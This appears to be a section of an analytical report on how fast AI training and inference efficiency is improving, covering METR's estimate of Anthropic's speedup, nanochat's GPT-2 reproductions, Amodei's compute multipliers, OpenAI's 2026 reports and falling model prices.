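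The result draws partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a speedup of 1.7 times, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. thezvi argues that the data from public models alone could still fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in the pace before or after it, but that the newer models rule this out.

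Adding internal models can distort a trend if older and newer models are dated differently. Suppose an index rises by one point a month and a company releases each model three months after training it. An analyst who dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training will see 15 points of progress in the last year instead of 12. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that frequent releases can also look like faster progress, and it tests for acceleration with four ways of selecting and spacing the data points. A shift of a few months in dating could explain part of a speedup of 1.9, but not all of it.

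The estimate also varies with choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the report, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate the company's speedup, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

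Indexes of this kind have shown the pace doubling before. When Ho, Denain and colleagues searched their scores for a break in the trend, they found one in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. But when they ran the same search on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one in 38 percent of cases on average. METR used a different analysis and had much better access, so its error rate may be lower. Still, one year of data from one company is a short record for judging a change of pace, and METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

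METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain and that other causes probably mattered in late 2025. According to Infobae, employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

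If training compute isn't growing faster, it is tempting to read the whole speedup as faster algorithmic progress. The formula C = k ln F + b shows where that leads. Of the 0.55 units gained each year at the frontier, more compute supplied about 0.25. If that part stays the same while the total grows faster, b has to supply all of the increase:

| Speedup in the index | Yearly rise in capability | Rise in b | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
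|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.30 | 6× |
| 1.5 times | 0.83 | 0.57 | 30× |
| 1.9 times | 1.05 | 0.79 | 110× |
| 2.8 times | 1.54 | 1.29 | 2,100× |

These figures are only illustrative, because AECI has its own scale and Anthropic's growth in compute may differ from the industry's. But a 110-fold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency is hard to believe, and METR's finding can be explained without it. A company can raise benchmark scores by moving compute from pretraining to training on problems with checkable answers, by letting models think for longer, or by collecting better exercises. METR notes that its index covers easily verified tasks, where such methods work best, and may therefore overstate real improvement. The slope k, which Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from models that Meta released between 2023 and 2024, may also have changed.

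Anthropic has better internal evidence on training efficiency. METR's list of what it could examine, reproduced by thezvi, includes historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on data efficiency. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

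## Reproductions of GPT-2 and developers' own figures

Companies disclose little about the efficiency of their newest training runs, but anyone can now train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $100. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, did so with nanochat, his open-source program for training a small chatbot from scratch. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in January, Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that training his slightly better model cost about $73.

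Both figures are rental prices. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, which comes to $43,008 at $8 an hour per processor. Karpathy's run took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which rents for around $24 an hour according to Willison (2025). Karpathy compared the two models by their CORE score, which combines the results of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

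The cost fell by a factor of 589 over seven years, which Karpathy rounds to 600. That is 9.2 halvings, or one every 9 months, and equals a factor of about 2.5 a year. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he calls this an underestimate because he expects further savings.

Karpathy's figure, a halving every 9 months, is close to the 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated. But his is in dollars, so unlike theirs it includes the effect of cheaper chips.

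### Separating the causes

Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how much each contributed:

- Cheaper hardware: 6 times. Byrnes takes Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent more operations per dollar each year and extends it over seven years (1.3^7 = 6.3).
- Better learning algorithms: 5 times. Karpathy's examples are changes to the network and Muon, a newer method for adjusting the parameters during training.
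- Software optimisation: 2.5 times. This means getting the same chips to do the same calculations faster.
- Better data: 8 times. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational text.

These factors multiply to 600. The table shows how much slower progress looks as one removes them.

| What the figure includes | Gain over seven years | Gain per year | Doubling time |
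|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600× | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Everything except hardware | 100× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Learning algorithms alone | 5× | 1.3× | 36 months |

The figure for learning algorithms and data is the fairest comparison with the 2024 study, whose estimate also includes both. Its doubling time of 16 months is slightly longer than the March range of 5 to 14 months but within the published range of 2 to 22 months.

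Byrnes chose the factors to see whether the 600-fold fall could fit his view that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself. He did not check the split in detail. The fall could fit his view, but the split can't confirm it. For example, if data had contributed a factor of 4 and algorithms a factor of 10, the total would be the same, and the doubling time for algorithms alone would be 25 months.

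Counting operations avoids most of this guesswork. According to nanochat's documentation, training a model of GPT-2's quality takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives GPT-2's own training compute from its 1.5 billion parameters and its number of training tokens, which OpenAI never published. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, it took 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the compute needed has since fallen by a factor of 22, halving every 19 months. If it was trained on 300 billion, the factor is 67 and the halving time is 14 months. Byrnes's factor of 40 corresponds to about 180 billion tokens.

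These rates are lower than the 2024 study's central estimate, although the choice of test should have made them higher. Educational text helps a model answer questions about knowledge and reasoning more than it helps with predicting arbitrary web pages. OpenAI also wasn't trying to reach a particular CORE score efficiently, since the test did not exist in 2019. But GPT-2 was already a transformer and was small by today's standards, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs and most of the compute savings that appear only in large runs.

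An undated forum post, *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, makes the same comparison for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 Nvidia V100 processors for 14.8 days. It estimates that OpenAI could now train an equally capable model on an equivalent cluster in under an hour. Excluding gains from more efficient hardware, it estimates that the training would take 170 times fewer operations. That is 7.4 halvings, which would take almost five years at the 8-month rate. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the two estimates are compatible, but nobody ran the experiment and the post describes its inputs as very uncertain.

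### Records on the same hardware

Karpathy keeps a public list of the fastest nanochat runs to beat GPT-2. They all use the same kind of machine, so cheaper or faster chips can't explain the improvement. The first three records, from nanochat's list, were:

| Date | Hours | CORE score | Bits per byte | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | 0.2585 | 0.748 | Starting point |
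| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 | 0.2578 | 0.745 | Larger model, less training, 8-bit numbers |
| February 2026 | 2.76 | 0.2602 | 0.746 | Larger batches of text |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Unlike perplexity, it doesn't depend on how a program splits the text into tokens.

The time fell by 9 percent in a few weeks. Part of this came from 8-bit numbers, which let a chip do each operation faster without reducing the number of operations. The scores also show that CORE is noisy at this level of detail. The run of 2 February predicted text better than the one before it but got a lower CORE score. Under nanochat's rules, entrants are therefore asked to report both measures.

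Progress before the list began was much faster. In October 2025 nanochat needed about 12 hours to pass GPT-2, so the time had fallen fourfold in three and a half months. At that rate, efficiency would have improved more than 100-fold in a year. But Karpathy says many of the improvements came from modded-nanogpt, an older project in which other programmers had already found them. The fourfold gain therefore shows how quickly a new program can catch up with known methods, but it is weak evidence of how quickly people discover new ones.

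Programmers had worked on modded-nanogpt for a related contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024. Contestants train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset. This test is more controlled than nanochat's comparison with 2019, because nobody can win by finding a better dataset, and the target is a loss rather than a score on exam-like questions. A commenter on Byrnes's post analysed the records and found that they came very unevenly over time.

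The speedrun still measures time, not operations. In 2024 contestants gained 9 percent by installing a newer version of PyTorch, their software library, without changing the learning algorithm. Contestants might also tune their methods to one small model. nanochat's rules try to prevent this by accepting only changes that should also work for models of other depths.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

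Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an estimate in January 2025. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he measures improvements as "compute multipliers", which are compute-equivalent gains expressed in dollars. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can score 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million. This example assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs.

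Amodei writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. Four multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 in the same year would give 1.2^4 × 2, or about 4.1.

Amodei says his team published a paper in 2020 that estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. He thinks the pace has probably risen significantly since, and guesses that it is now "maybe ~4x/year", a doubling every 6 months, but he gives no data for this.

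A gain of 1.68 times a year is a doubling every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown found that rate for image classifiers in 2020, when they and Amodei all worked at OpenAI, so the figure almost certainly comes from their study. The rise from 1.68 to 4 therefore compares image recognition with language models, so it is weak evidence that progress sped up.

The two figures may also cover different things. Amodei counts ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware as compute multipliers, and says that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He notes that the 1.68 figure leaves both out. If his figure of 4 includes hardware that provides 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, the remaining improvement is about 3.1 times a year, or a doubling every 7.4 months.

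Byrnes finds Amodei's figure hard to believe. If companies had found only three tenfold improvements in seven years, those alone would have made training 1,000 times as efficient. He reads Amodei as claiming a gain of at least 3,000 times over that period once smaller improvements are included. Byrnes can't find enough improvements in published research to explain a gain that large, and he suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

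One of his examples involves utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. This makes training 1.5 times as fast, and the company could fairly call it a compute multiplier. But the company now has twice the chips at the original utilisation, so it can do only twice as many operations as before. Multiplying the 2 by the 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase.

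Chips that work with less precise numbers create a similar problem. A company may buy such chips and then adapt its training method so that the lower precision does little harm. If the change cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, one analyst could attribute the saving to better hardware and another to better algorithms, and anyone who combined their figures would count the saving twice.

One commenter replied to Byrnes that Amodei was guessing at the current rate and had not said that it applied to all seven years. Byrnes changed his wording slightly but called this reading too generous, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. The commenter's reading fits Amodei's text better. If the rate was 1.68 times a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the total gain over seven years would be about 330 times, which is still large but roughly a tenth of the figure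 Byrnes attributes to Amodei.

Another commenter collected published utilisation figures for large training runs. They range from 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019 to 55 percent for MegaScale in 2024, with Llama 4 at 39 percent in 2025. Engineers have evidently worked hard just to keep utilisation steady as clusters grew. The figures support Byrnes's point that such work can't produce an exponential trend, since utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, but they don't show that Amodei counted the work twice.

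The same commenter listed more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, drawn from the recent Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The commenter estimated that Muon alone gives a roughly twofold gain. One of the researchers replied that the team knew about many of these techniques but had studied only the period up to 2023. The missing techniques therefore weaken Byrnes's estimate for recent years more than they weaken the experiments.

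Others thought that Amodei's multipliers obviously include better data. Byrnes doubts it because of the wording, but data could matter a lot. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The commenter saw no published algorithm that would explain the difference. Byrnes suspects that the training text explains it, since Gopher's collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. Private data or methods can evidently put one developer years ahead of others, so Amodei could be right about Anthropic even if published research shows slower progress.

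### OpenAI's reports of November 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers the inputs to the company's research, the research process and the resulting models. None of its three main findings measures training efficiency. The most prominent is that AI agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate ranges from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

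The share of completed tasks shows how useful agents are to researchers, not how much compute the agents' work saves. OpenAI also warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months, but nobody has measured whether teams would get as much done after making that trade.

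OpenAI scores the resulting models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, along with OpenAI's caveat that its models score higher on this version than on the original. Epoch AI finds a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024 for the leading models of all companies. The small difference could therefore come from the way OpenAI calculates its index. Neither rate separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

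Four days later, OpenAI released figures closer to the subject of the 2024 study. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy loss) of the company's pretrained models on a fixed set of code from its codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

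The loss alone can't show whether this apparent jump came from better algorithms, because loss also depends on how much compute was used in training. If OpenAI had matched GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, efficiency would have risen tenfold, but OpenAI's chart would show no progress. A much larger training run with unchanged methods would appear as a large improvement. To estimate efficiency, researchers would need to know how much compute each model used and how strongly the loss on this particular code responds to compute.

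OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and in smaller part to automation. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. It reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The slow period is also in doubt. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. From this, thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning. That probably explains why the finished models improved, but OpenAI could also have used better pretraining methods to make its models cheaper instead of better.

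OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, longer tokens would have raised the later models' loss and hidden some of their progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts it's possible.

Microsoft has since tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's code and reported a loss of 0.819. The model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so outsiders can compare the two companies' models directly. If both companies also published how much compute they used, researchers could begin to repeat the 2024 analysis with current models and a single test.

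### The price of using a model

A developer pays for training once, while users pay for each answer the model produces. The cost of an answer depends on the number of operations per token, the number of tokens and the price of each operation. The seller then adds a margin or accepts a loss. Better pretraining is one of several things that can lower the cost.

Using a smaller model is the simplest way to make answers cheaper. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that a model with 10 billion parameters would match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla if it trained on about 14.5 trillion tokens. This would take about 50 percent more training compute, but each token the model produced would need a seventh of the operations. The price of using the model could therefore fall sevenfold even though its training became less efficient. The law's constants are faulty, so the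 exact numbers are unreliable, but developers do face this tradeoff between training compute and the compute needed to run the model.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the trend in prices in another 2025 paper, *The Price of Progress*. According to the passage Byrnes quotes, they looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Many companies can offer the same open model, which leaves little room for a high margin. The remaining gain was about 3 times a year, a doubling every 7.6 months.

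This is very close to Ho and colleagues' 8 months and Amodei's 6, but Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the three figures measure different things. He thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of using models, because better large models let developers reach the same quality with smaller and smaller ones. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of this year's best model might do as well as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of an older model.

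A commenter objected that distillation should bring only a single gain, when developers first adopt it, and that small and large models should then improve at the same rate. Byrnes replied that this is how prices keep falling, because a small model that improves along with the large ones will reach a level that used to require a bigger model. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size. The cost of training the large model affects the price trend only through whatever the seller adds to recover it.

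In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a much faster fall in price, by a factor of about 13 a year, or a halving every 3.2 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI tracked the cost of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models that got at least 81.25 percent right. The data start in 2023.

Epoch AI did not try to isolate the effect of algorithms, so its figure includes the effects of cheaper chips, competition between sellers, smaller models and shorter answers. This accounts for at least part of the difference from 3 times a year. Prices fell faster on tests without randomised questions, which suggests that some developers also tuned their models to the tests.

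Individual cases also differ widely from the average. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question, while GPT-5.6 Luna, released about a year and a half later, matched its score for $0.0004 per question. That is a 750-fold reduction, or more than 80-fold per year. On FrontierMath, prices barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Across five benchmarks, prices fell by 66 percent a quarter at first (a factor of 75 over a year) but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later (a factor of 4.7). Tom's Hardware points out that energy and computer hardware became much more expensive in 2026. Sellers may have passed those costs on to users even as models became more efficient, so the slowdown doesn't show that training methods are improving more slowly.
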